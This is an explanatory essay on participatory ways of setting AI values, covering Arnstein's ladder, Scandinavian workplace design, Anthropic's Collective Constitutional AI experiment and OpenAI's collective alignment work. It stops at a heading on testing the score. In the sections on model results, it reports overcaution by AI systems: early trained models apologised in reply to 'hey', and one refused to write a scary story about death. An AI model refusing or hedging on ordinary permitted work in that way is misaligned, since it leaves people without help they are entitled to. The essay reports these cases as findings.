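# Participatory and community-grounded methods for setting values in AI governance

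## What participation in setting AI values means

Participatory methods in AI governance are procedures that let people outside a legislature, agency or company influence the values its AI systems follow. Some collect views by survey, others bring people together for days of discussion, and a few give a community the right to refuse a system. Participation covers this whole range, while consultation is the narrower case in which people give their views and someone else decides. City planners, trade unions and rural sociologists were already arguing over the difference between the two in the 1960s and 1970s, and much of today's vocabulary comes from them.

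### Where values enter

A legislature writes values into AI when it bans one use and permits another. Codes of practice turn a statute's general duties into steps a firm can follow. Public agencies add their own values when they decide what to buy. In the United States, agencies deploy AI systems that help determine which families receive food assistance, which children the state takes from their homes and whom the police watch (Pandey and Saxena, 2026, *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*). An agency can use a purchase contract to decide what such a system predicts before anyone outside the agency has heard of it. Developers also make choices when they assemble training data, and those choices can alter a model's outputs (Frazier, 2026, *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*).

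The most explicit statement of a general-purpose chatbot's values is often a document written by the company that makes it. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" is a value judgement, and that a more intelligent model would still require one: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

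To train a model on such a document, a company can have an existing model use it to generate conversations in which the principles matter, answers that fit them, and rankings of answers. The company then trains later models on this material to make them more likely to answer as the document describes. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* outlines this procedure and warns that the trained model may still depart from the text. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for human readers, but also trains models towards it and tests them against it. A member of the public who gets a sentence changed therefore changes what the model is trained to do, but how closely the model follows the new sentence depends on how well the training works.

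Many value choices never appear in a document of this kind because they look like technical settings. Suppose a welfare office receives 10,000 claims a year, of which 200 are fraudulent, and buys software that scores each claim from 0 to 100 for risk of fraud. With the cut-off at 80, the office investigates 300 claims and finds 120 frauds, while 180 honest claimants wait for their money. With the cut-off at 60, it investigates 1,000 claims and finds 180 frauds. The lower cut-off catches 60 more frauds and puts 640 more honest people under investigation. The office can't use statistics alone to decide whether that is a good trade, because whoever sets the cut-off has to judge how bad it is to pay a false claim and how bad it is to leave a family without rent.

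In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning give the example of video systems for office teams, some of which transmit a blurred view of each room and others a clear one. Blurring gives workers more privacy but makes it harder for colleagues to see who is in, and an engineer who chooses one view makes that trade-off for everyone in the building.

### Who might choose, and what they would be choosing

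Several groups could claim a say over the welfare office's cut-off. The public is everyone who lives under the policy, most of whom will never file a claim. The affected community is the claimants and their families, who share circumstances and bear the effects even if they never use the software. An expert has relevant knowledge from training or practice, so a caseworker with twenty years on the job qualifies as well as a statistician. "Stakeholder" is the broadest term and includes anyone with an interest, even the company that sold the software.

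Friedman and her colleagues divide stakeholders into direct ones, who interact with a system or its output, and indirect ones, who feel its effects. They observe that designers of computerised medical records often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but neglected patients. They also admit that everyone could count as an indirect stakeholder in some designs, and suggest giving priority to people the system affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat. This still leaves many cases undecided. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) add that deciding whom to include gets harder as a system's reach grows. They contrast a medical tool, which affects a fairly narrow set of people, with a system for public administration, which affects a whole society, and ChatGPT, which affects people across the world.

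A second set of distinctions concerns what people contribute. A value is something a person considers important, and Friedman and her colleagues include friendship, clean air and morning tea. A norm is a rule of conduct, and a preference is a choice between given options. A claimant may value privacy, endorse the norm that the office must not read bank records without notice, and prefer a short form to a long one. The same value can support different norms. Friedman and her colleagues mention that Inuit families living in an igloo kept some forms of privacy through shared conventions, whereas most Western households rely on separate rooms. A method that records only preferences, such as asking people which of two chatbot answers they like better, leaves someone else to work out the norm behind the choice.

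### Being heard and holding power

The best-known scale of participation comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) drew on federal programmes for urban renewal and poverty relief, and on Model Cities, a federal scheme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods, which she had advised. She ranked participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result. She called the two lowest rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism, and the top three citizen power.

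| Rung | What citizens get | Arnstein's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | A place on a rubber-stamp committee | Urban renewal officials used advisory committees to "educate" their members |
| 2. Therapy | A cure for their supposed failings | A hospital doctor sent a sick baby home and the baby died; the local anti-poverty board invited the father to child-care sessions |
| 3. Informing | Facts, with no channel for reply | An official in Providence gave a technical defence of four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one |
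| 4. Consultation | A chance to give opinions | Organisers in New Haven asked a hostile meeting for a show of hands on whether it favoured a health clinic |
| 5. Placation | Some influence, but no right to decide | Officials put a few hand-picked poor residents on boards where others could outvote them |
| 6. Partnership | A negotiated share in decisions | Philadelphia residents won five of eleven seats and a veto over plans going to the city council |
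| 7. Delegated power | The dominant say over a programme | A neighbourhood corporation in New Haven held eleven of twenty-one board seats |
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of a programme | A Cleveland neighbourhood corporation received $1.8 million to plan and develop local businesses |

The most important division on Arnstein's ladder is between the fifth and sixth rungs. Below it, citizens may speak and officials may listen, but nothing obliges the officials to act. Arnstein thought consultation could still be useful. In Denver, planners wanted to offer consumer education to residents who were paying high prices at local shops. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions in the neighbourhood instead. The residents improved the plan, but they had no power to make the planners accept the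 change.

Arnstein was more critical of surveys. Repeated studies had found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing what else was available. She suggested that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. The surveys recorded the women's preferences among a few modest requests, which is poor evidence of what they valued.

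Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five cities in the Model Cities programme reached a significant degree of power-sharing, and in all but one of those it began with angry demands from residents. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to mobilise a protest against the city's grant application, then rewrote its section on citizen participation, which the city submitted word for word. They also secured more than $20,000 a month for their own organisers, planners and other staff. Arnstein thought such funding essential because residents without their own technicians had to rely on the city's.

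Arnstein herself acknowledged several of the ladder's limits. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and real programmes might need 150 rungs. She also listed serious objections to community control, including that it encourages separatism, fragments public services, costs more, conflicts with professional standards, and lets opportunists within a minority group exploit their neighbours. She replied that its embittered advocates believed every other remedy had failed. That is a reason to try community control, but it is weaker evidence that it works. The ladder also ranks arrangements by power alone, so a high rung does not guarantee a good decision.

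By this measure, the process behind both company documents looks like consultation. Anthropic sought feedback on its constitution from outside experts. OpenAI lets any employee propose changes to the Model Spec and reports that public feedback has led to many revisions, but its own staff approve the final text. A guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, asks governments and companies to say whether "engagement" means gathering input for other people's decisions or giving stakeholders binding power over how a system operates. It cites a review of about eighty participatory AI projects, which found that most had offered the first kind.

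Whether consultation is enough depends on what participation is for. Maas and Moreno Inglés separate instrumental reasons (people who know the situation help to build a better system) from intrinsic ones (people should have a say over what governs their lives). Denver was a success on the instrumental view but fell short on the intrinsic one. On the intrinsic view, they hold that only the top of Arnstein's ladder is enough, including the option of refusing a system altogether.

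They defend this against the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argues that participation is slow and expensive, may lead to worse-informed decisions, and needs a justification that AI does not supply, since AI creates no new coercion. They reply that people in digital societies cannot opt out of AI once hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. This argument is persuasive for welfare claimants, who have nowhere else to go, but less persuasive for someone who can close a chatbot.

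### Where the practice comes from

Scandinavian workplace design supplied one model of participation backed by power. Researchers there had worked with unions since the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard's project with Norwegian metalworkers, and Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, attributes the collaboration to a shared commitment to industrial democracy. The most famous project was UTOPIA, which Ehn led. Lundin (2005), in *Designing Democracy*, dates it to 1981–86 and traces it to the threat that computers posed to printing jobs. Unions had until then tried to soften the effects of new technology through legislation and agreements. UTOPIA's researchers argued that existing equipment reflected employers' interests and left too little room for such bargaining, so workers needed to develop alternatives.

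In the UTOPIA project, graphic workers and computer scientists worked together in a laboratory in Stockholm. They tested early designs with what Bødker and Ehn, in *Co-operative Design*, call low-tech prototypes, so that printers could judge a system before it was built. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union helped fund the project and appointed a group to follow it. In 1983 the project published requirement specifications, which listed what workers should demand of new technology, and unions used them in collective bargaining. Pandey and Saxena credit UTOPIA with a legal agreement, which goes further than Lundin's account, but they are right that the workers' influence rested on a union that did not depend on the employer's goodwill. According to an observer Lundin cites, by 1990 Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries.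 It is hard to say how much UTOPIA contributed to this, because Swedish unions were powerful anyway.

In Colombia, the contested resource was knowledge. The sociologist Orlando Fals-Borda gave up his professorship in 1970 to work with the peasant movement. He and a few colleagues founded La Rosca, a circle of activist researchers who lived among the people they studied. Peasants helped set the research agenda, interpret the data and put the findings to political use. This method, now called participatory action research, took longer to form than the usual account suggests. *In search of the ontology of participation in Participatory Action Research* (Díaz-Arévalo, 2022) shows from Fals-Borda's papers that he barely mentioned participation at the 1977 symposium in Cartagena, which some later writers treated as the method's launch. There he mostly criticized himself and his allies for bringing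 their own Marxist preconceptions to the work, which kept peasants from describing their situation in their own terms.

Exchanges with researchers in Tanzania, India and elsewhere changed his approach. By the time of a 1980 forum in Ljubljana, he was arguing that researchers should support people's own analysis rather than supply a theory for it. The lesson also applies to asking communities about AI, because even a sympathetic outsider who writes the questions and sorts the answers can end up hearing mostly their own views.

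Value sensitive design, which Friedman and her colleagues developed in the United States, gives the designer a larger role. A team works out what a value means, studies how people understand and rank it, and examines how the technology helps or hinders it, going back and forth among these tasks. In one project, the researchers broke informed consent into parts such as disclosure, comprehension and agreement, and checked web browsers against them. They found that browsers still accepted all cookies by default in 1999, as they had in 1995, and built new controls into the Mozilla browser.

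In another project, a simulation to help cities plan land use and transport, the team itself committed to fairness, accountability and democracy. It then let users choose measures that reflected their other concerns, such as how much farmland a plan would consume. The approach makes value choices visible early, while they are still easy to change. It does not require designers to let others make any of those choices, and Friedman and her colleagues refer readers to the Scandinavian tradition for ways to equalise power.

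Arguments over AI's values now divide along similar lines. Some people want a representative cross-section of the public to set the rules, because everyone has to live with AI systems. Advocates for affected communities object that a cross-section can drown out the few people who bear most of the harm, and want those people to choose. Others want experts and practitioners to draft the rules, because a nurse or a benefits lawyer can see how a rule will affect an actual case. Those who follow Arnstein most closely hold that participation without power is not worth having, whoever takes part.

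## Asking a representative public to write the principles

The argument for asking a representative public to write the principles starts from how few people write them now. A handful of companies control how the main chatbots behave, and a small team inside each company writes the rules. Anthropic concedes in a policy memo, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), that "a small number of AI developers" set most of these values and that the public has had little chance to weigh in.

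Those developers know how to train a model, but that doesn't mean they know whether a chatbot should offer an opinion on abortion, or how blunt it should be with a user who is seriously ill. People disagree about such questions for reasons that have little to do with engineering, and they all have to live with the result. If no one's view starts out worth more than anyone else's, each person has an equal claim to a say.

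Millions of people can't write a document together, so advocates turn to sampling. From a random sample of 1,000 people, a pollster can usually estimate the share of a country that holds some view to within about three percentage points, almost regardless of the country's size. Everyone has the same chance of being in the sample, although nobody elects its members. Sampling can also reach people who would never respond to an open consultation because they are busy or doubt that anyone would listen.

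This argument is strong against the status quo, in which most people have no say at all. It is weaker when some people have more at stake than others, as advocates for affected communities point out. It also applies across borders. If living with a chatbot gives someone a claim to a say, a user in Lagos has as good a claim as a user in Ohio, but a sample of Americans excludes the user in Lagos.

Anthropic tried the idea in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation that tests ways for the public to steer technology. CIP thought Anthropic's training method suited public input because it relies on written principles, which the public can read and propose. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) likewise contrasts this method with the older one of training on crowdworkers' ratings, where the values are hard for an outsider to identify. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues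 (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* and defend it partly with the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about values may still accept a fair process for choosing them.

### Recruiting and voting

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. It did not match by race because its tools did not track it. Each recruit first answered two questions, one about topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and one about news they had read in the past four months. Only people who picked generative AI both times could take part. Pilots without this filter had produced spam and off-topic submissions, including one about going on vacation.

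Participants then used Polis, an open-source wiki-survey built by Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues. In a wiki-survey, people vote as many times as they like and define the topics by adding statements, and the order in which they see statements adapts to earlier votes (Small, Bjorkegren et al., *Polis*, 2021). Activists, journalists and governments had used Polis since 2012. Its most consequential use was in Taiwan, where citizens debated how to regulate Uber and online alcohol sales.

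The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants saw one statement at a time and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The researchers had written 21 seed statements because people in the pilots without examples were often confused about what to propose. Participants had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before adding statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 votes each. CIP staff then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they judged irrelevant or infeasible, which left 275 statements.

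These totals work out to at most about 139 votes per surviving statement. That gives each statement a margin of error of around six to eight percentage points, assuming a random sample, which a survey company's matched recruits only approximate.

### Scoring agreement between groups

Polis first sorts participants by how they vote. It records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then reduces the votes to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. Finally, it divides the map into between two and five opinion groups, choosing the number that separates them best. In the Anthropic experiment, it found two groups.

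For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement by adding one to the number of agreements and dividing by the number of votes plus two. Nine agreements in ten votes therefore count as 10/12, or 83%, which keeps a few early votes from producing an extreme result. Group-aware consensus is the product of these estimates:

GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group 1) × P(agree with s | group 2) × … × P(agree with s | group n)

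A score of 1 means that everyone in every group agrees, and a score of 0 means that at least one group rejects the statement entirely. Suppose there are two groups, one of 800 people and one of 200, and everyone votes on two statements. Leaving out the small correction, the results are:

| | Support among the 800 | Support among the 200 | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
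| Statement A | 98% | 50% | 88.4% | 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49 |
| Statement B | 87% | 85% | 86.6% | 0.87 × 0.85 = 0.74 |

A simple vote count would put A ahead. Group-aware consensus puts B well ahead because it gives both groups equal weight, and half of the smaller group doesn't support A. The lowest-scoring principle in the public's constitution scored 0.723, so B would have been included and A would not.

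The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three, 0.66 with four and 0.59 with five. To reach 0.723, a statement needs about 85% support in each group if there are two groups, and about 94% if there are five. Scores from Polis exercises that found different numbers of groups therefore can't be compared directly.

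*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description is fair for minorities scattered across the groups. In the example, Statement B would be accepted even if the 134 people who did not support it were the ones the rule would hurt. The description is too harsh when a minority votes alike often enough to form its own group, since it can then block a statement that most people like. Voting "pass" also counts against a statement as much as disagreeing does, so an unfamiliar idea can fail without anyone opposing it.

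### Turning statements into a model

Anthropic's own constitution at the time had 58 principles, in which the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas. They took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas, which set the threshold at 0.723. They matched the length because they were not changing the training method and worried that it might fail on a very different document.

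Next they merged similar statements and rewrote each one as an instruction for comparing answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles. In training, a grader model picked which of two answers to a prompt better fitted a principle, and those choices shaped the final model.

The researchers trained a Public model on the public's constitution and a Standard model on Anthropic's. Both had the same underlying training data, settings, prompts and random seed, so only the constitution differed. Early versions of both overemphasized harmlessness, and one answered "hey" with an apology for its previous inappropriate responses. The researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight.

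### What changed

The public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped in about half of their concepts, by the researchers' count. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. It had no close match for Anthropic's principles on giving medical advice or on whether an answer is suitable for children.

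The models performed similarly on most tests. For the last two rows below, people chatted with two models at once and picked the answers they preferred. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, with an existing Anthropic model fixed at zero.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of knowledge and language (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
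| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Huang and colleagues label the harmlessness result "Harmfulness" in their table but discuss it as harmlessness in the text, and then conclude that people found the Standard model slightly more "helpful". They probably mean harmlessness, since a higher Elo score reflects more wins. If so, the Public model did slightly worse, but a 22-point gap means raters would prefer the Standard model only about 53% of the time.

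The clearest difference was in social bias, measured with BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. One might mention an old man and a young man and ask which one struggled with a phone, without giving enough information to tell. The Public model had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions, including age, race, religion and disability. The gap was especially large for disability, which fits the public's principle about being accessible to disabled people.

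The experiment can't establish that public involvement caused this. The two constitutions differed in length, tone and repetition as well as in who wrote them, and the team reported one trained model for each. A third constitution, written by Anthropic's staff in the public's style, would have helped show whether the source of the principles mattered.

OpinionQA, a test of political opinion, compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives, and the Public model's were two to three percentage points less representative than the Standard model's for every political group. The researchers think this is because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the model may have been doing what participants wanted, since a person can hold firm views on gun control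 and still want a chatbot not to give an opinion on it. Measuring whether a model shares the public's opinions is therefore a poor way to test whether it follows the public's rules.

Individual answers suggest that particular principles had an effect. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it was not, while the Standard model said it had no view on "controversial claims". A less welcome example is the Public model's refusal to write a scary story about death. The public's constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary", but whoever proposed that line may have been thinking of a menacing chatbot. Two of the researchers wrote the prompts for these examples to bring out differences, so the examples can't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use. None of the tests directly measured how well either model followed its constitution.

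### How much of it was the public's own

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the blog post that announced the results in October 2023, lists many judgement calls the team made. The first was which public to ask. The team considered recruiting through social media adverts, or through groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, before settling on a US sample.

The researchers then screened the sample for people who had recently both read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. This probably narrowed the sample more than they assumed. They expected little distortion because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but the screening required much more than having heard of ChatGPT. It gave the team cleaner submissions but excluded people who don't follow AI news, even though they have the same claim as anyone else under the argument from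 equality.

The seed statements may also have influenced the result more than the researchers thought. The researchers judged a material difference unlikely because participants ended up with 275 statements to vote on. Yet at least nine of the 21 seeds are recognisable in the final constitution, some almost word for word, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's own principles, including the ban on endorsing "torture, slavery, or cruelty". Participants presumably agreed with these statements, since they voted for them, but part of the overlap between the two constitutions exists because the researchers included Anthropic's ideas among the seeds.

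Moderation removed three-quarters of what people submitted. Much of that was repetition, but some was substantive. One participant wanted to keep people with criminal records from using the AI, and another wanted the AI to report illegal activity. The moderators removed both proposals because a constitution could not put them into effect. As a result, participants could influence the chatbot's answers but had no say over who could use it or how the company ran it.

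Merging similar statements changed how much each idea counted. Ten statements about bias and objectivity became four principles, while Anthropic's constitution kept the word "harmless" six times. The team didn't want an idea to gain weight just because several people had submitted it independently. Anthropic isn't sure this was the right choice and says that keeping the duplicates might have better preserved majority opinion. The team had also built a prototype on All Our Ideas, a platform that asks people to choose between pairs of statements, but dropped it at the last minute. That format could have shown which principles people cared about most, which approval votes don't reveal.

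*C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write effective constitutions, left the public's constitution out of its final set of principles because researchers had modified the original statements. It instead used the original statements that participants most agreed and most disagreed with.

A more basic problem is that selecting for consensus left the developer in control of much of what divided the public. Two of the seed statements took opposite sides on whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. The opinion groups split on both, so neither became a principle. A model still has to respond when a user asks for something that benefits them at other people's expense. Without an instruction from the public, its behaviour depends on its other principles and on whatever else the developer trained it to do.

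Agreement was high, with a median statement score of 0.70, and Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation might transcend partisan divides. But the final list includes principles that hardly anyone could oppose, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most acceptable". Other principles conflict, such as one favouring answers "without filter" and another forbidding advice on breaking the law. The researchers acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

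Other selection rules would treat disagreement differently. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared several in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, using Americans' opinions about protest. On controversial questions, choosing the most popular opinions was about as likely as choosing at random, or more likely, to leave people with nothing on the list they approved of. Favouring opinions with support across political groups worked better, and rules based on "justified representation" usually did better still when the list was very short. If 1,000 people vote to fill a list of five, such a rule guarantees that in any group of 200 who share an opinion, at least one person approves of something on the list.

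That guarantee suits a short report to a legislature, which can weigh rival opinions. It would add less to a constitution with 75 principles, because nearly everyone will already find something in it to like. In the dispute over liberty and the common good, a proportional rule might include both statements, and someone would still have to decide between them to avoid giving the grader model contradictory instructions.

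*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes the more radical claim that there is no definite collective will to discover, and that tools like Polis can only construct useful approximations of it. The 0.723 threshold partly supports this, since the researchers themselves say that no "true" cut-off existed. Still, some approximations are better than others. Outsiders can check far more of a constitution that 1,002 people voted on, with the data and code published, than of one that a company's staff wrote in private.

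### What reached Claude, and what came after

The Public model was a research model, and Anthropic did not adopt its constitution. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (March 2024) reports that the company did take one principle from it, an instruction to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and credits this addition with reducing stereotype bias. Most of Claude 3's other principles were the ones Anthropic had published in May 2023. About half of the public's ideas already had counterparts in that list, so the single addition understates how much the public and Anthropic agreed. But the new idea Anthropic chose to add was uncontroversial. In January 2026 the company replaced the list with a much longer constitution by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues.

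*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that the experiment proved participatory constitution-making technically feasible. It did for Anthropic, but it is less certain that others could do the same, because Anthropic doubts that the team could have trained the models without working closely with the people who invented the method.

Developers have shown interest in public input but have not let the public draft the principles. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a June 2023 pilot with CIP that used a wiki-survey to rank the US public's concerns about AI. OpenAI also funded outside experiments in collective decision-making. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that companies have explored such methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. CIP has adapted the approach for smaller groups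 in a project called Community Models.

Anthropic has since run two far larger consultations, though neither asked people to write or vote on principles for training a model. In late 2025, it surveyed 51,993 Americans about their attitudes to AI, in a nationally representative poll that it plans to repeat. That December it also invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears, and Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on conversations from 159 countries. This second group is much more international than the 2023 sample, but everyone in it already used Claude.

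The closest thing to a successor is a proposal for state-backed models. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that a government's model can have a democratic legitimacy that a commercial one cannot, and proposes that participants draft a constitution, test it, criticise the results and revise it. The 2023 participants never saw how a model behaved under their rules. In a second round, they could have read the refusal to tell a scary story and decided whether they had intended it.

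## Turning public ratings of AI answers into rules

Researchers can also show people several chatbot replies to the same request, ask which is best, and infer a principle that would explain the choices. For example, people could compare a refusal to write a scary story with a decent ghost story and pick the one they wanted without drafting a principle.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company tried this with its Model Spec. OpenAI wanted participants' reasoning about many particular cases, rather than comments on the whole document, so that it could compare that reasoning with its own principles. Someone who has never thought about what "objectivity" requires of a chatbot can still say which of two answers is better.

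The same choice between two answers can support several rules. Suppose a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and a participant prefers an answer that lists pros and cons to one that argues in favour. The participant may want chatbots to stay neutral on politics, may oppose a basic income, or may just have found the other answer too long. Whoever writes the rule also has to decide how broadly it should apply, since it will govern millions of conversations based on a judgment about one.

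### Comparing the public with the Model Spec

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

OpenAI chose synthetic prompts to cover situations where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that uses the same data, lists the twelve parts of the Model Spec that the prompts draw on, including fairness, empathy, erotica and the targeted manipulation of political views. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four answers to each and explaining the ranking. A model wrote three of the answers to reflect different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chat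 models, wrote the fourth.

The Model Spec doesn't include rankings, so OpenAI gave it to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and told the model to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. OpenAI calls this the Model Spec Ranker. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

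Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty, not overstepping the user's request, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is weaker evidence for the Spec than it looks, because some of it may come from what the ranker had already learned about people's tastes. OpenAI had trained the ranker on human preference data, and admits that this probably influences how it interprets the Spec, much of which is open to interpretation. OpenAI could have tested for this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec, or with a deliberately different one.

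### From disagreements to draft rules

OpenAI took the biggest gaps between the crowd and the ranker and tried two ways of drafting changes to close them.

In the automated method, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements and proposed new wording. The ranker then ranked the answers again under the revised Spec, and the system kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the crowd's. OpenAI tried giving the drafting model large batches of conversations, which could reveal broad patterns, and single conversations, which let it reason more about subtle issues. The proposals from the two approaches overlapped substantially.

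In the researcher-led method, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. A model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or did not address it. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the AI to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed.

The researcher-led check is better evidence of what people meant because it uses the reasons they gave. The automated method favours any wording that shifts the ranker's results in the right direction, even if participants would not recognise that wording as their view. A different underlying model might also have favoured different changes. The automated method's advantage is scale, since testing proposals takes hundreds of thousands of rankings, far more than the staff who know the Spec's intended meaning could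 produce by hand.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. In a clarification, participants wanted something that OpenAI had already intended but had worded loosely in the Spec. OpenAI warned that it would be less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Users and developers can't override the rules at the top.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a commercial summary of the study, quotes one clarification that OpenAI adopted. It replaced text allowing "general persuasive political content" with text allowing political content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of which politician, party or campaign it concerns. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them.

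Many participants also wanted the model to tailor political content more closely to its audience. OpenAI refused, citing the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched a position it already held, but deferred the change until it had done more research and product work on safeguards.

OpenAI's internal reviewers made these decisions by weighing the crowd's preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the data could not reveal. Their argument against tailored political content is good, because someone ranking a single persuasive message has no reason to picture a campaign sending a million different ones. But participants had no chance to hear that argument, answer it or reconsider.

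The changes appeared in the Model Spec of 12 September 2025. In its *Model Release Notes* for that date, OpenAI credits the collective alignment process with "several other improvements", alongside much larger changes to the authority levels and new rules for AI agents.

### Recording the reasons

CoVal, which OpenAI released in January 2026, addresses the problem that rankings don't show people's reasons for them. After ranking the four answers to a prompt, participants in the original study also saw six criteria that an answer might meet, such as citing evidence or staying neutral, and rated each from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant "do this", a negative one meant "avoid this", and the size showed how much the person cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which no one else saw.

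Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as a demand to be neutral and also take a side. That left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, which they released in two forms. The full set keeps every usable criterion, including those that conflict, and averages about 15 per prompt. The core set keeps at most four per prompt. A language model, with human review, produced the core set by rewriting every criterion as a positive instruction, merging duplicates and selecting the highest-rated criteria that were compatible.

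One prompt came from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Some of its criteria, in paraphrase, show how much the selection matters:

| Criterion in the full set | Crowd's average view | Core set |
|---|---|---|
| Warn about the legal risks of discrimination | Do this | Kept |
| Avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes | Do this | Became "challenge sexist stereotypes" |
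| Encourage advertising jobs for men only | Avoid this | Became an instruction not to do so |
| State a clear moral objection | Do this | Left out |
| Stay neutral and don't scold | Do this | Left out |

The crowd on average favoured both a moral objection and a non-judgmental tone, which are hard to combine. Whether a chatbot should tell a user that he is wrong is perhaps the main value question in the conversation, and the core set doesn't answer it. The rewriting also made one criterion more demanding, since it now requires a model to challenge a stereotype rather than just avoid repeating it.

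The selection also does not always remove conflicts. For a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", the core set includes both a rule against expressing personal opinions and a rule to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Some religious parents would regard that affirmation as an opinion. GPT-5's chat model received credit for the affirmation in the published scores, although its sample script left a blank for the parent to fill in the family's belief.

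### Scoring an answer

Hitzig and colleagues turned the criteria into a score for any answer. In the full set, each criterion that the answer satisfies contributes:

contribution = mean signed rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

An answer's score is the sum of the contributions from the criteria it satisfies, divided by the highest possible total for that prompt. Suppose 16 people give a criterion a mean rating of 6. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the criterion contributes 6 × 2 = 12. A second criterion, rated 8 by only the person who wrote it, contributes 8 × 1 = 8. If these are the only two criteria, the maximum is 20, and an answer that satisfies only the first scores 12/20, or 0.6.

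The fourth root is a compromise between averaging the ratings and adding them up. With the mean alone, one rating of 8 would beat sixteen ratings of 6. A sum would put the sixteen ahead by 96 to 8. The fourth root gives sixteen raters twice the weight of one.

That still gives individuals a lot of influence. An average prompt had about 17 participants and 15 criteria. If six of those were the prepared ones that everyone rated, the other nine each came from a single person. At 12 points for each shared criterion and 8 for each individual one, both groups would contribute 72 points, so half the score would rest on criteria rated only by the people who wrote them. This lets unusual concerns affect the score, but it makes the full score a poor measure of what the crowd as a whole wants.

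Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, the mean is zero and the criterion contributes nothing, as if nobody cared about it. The core score has no weights, so an answer that meets three of the four criteria gets 0.75.

### Testing the score

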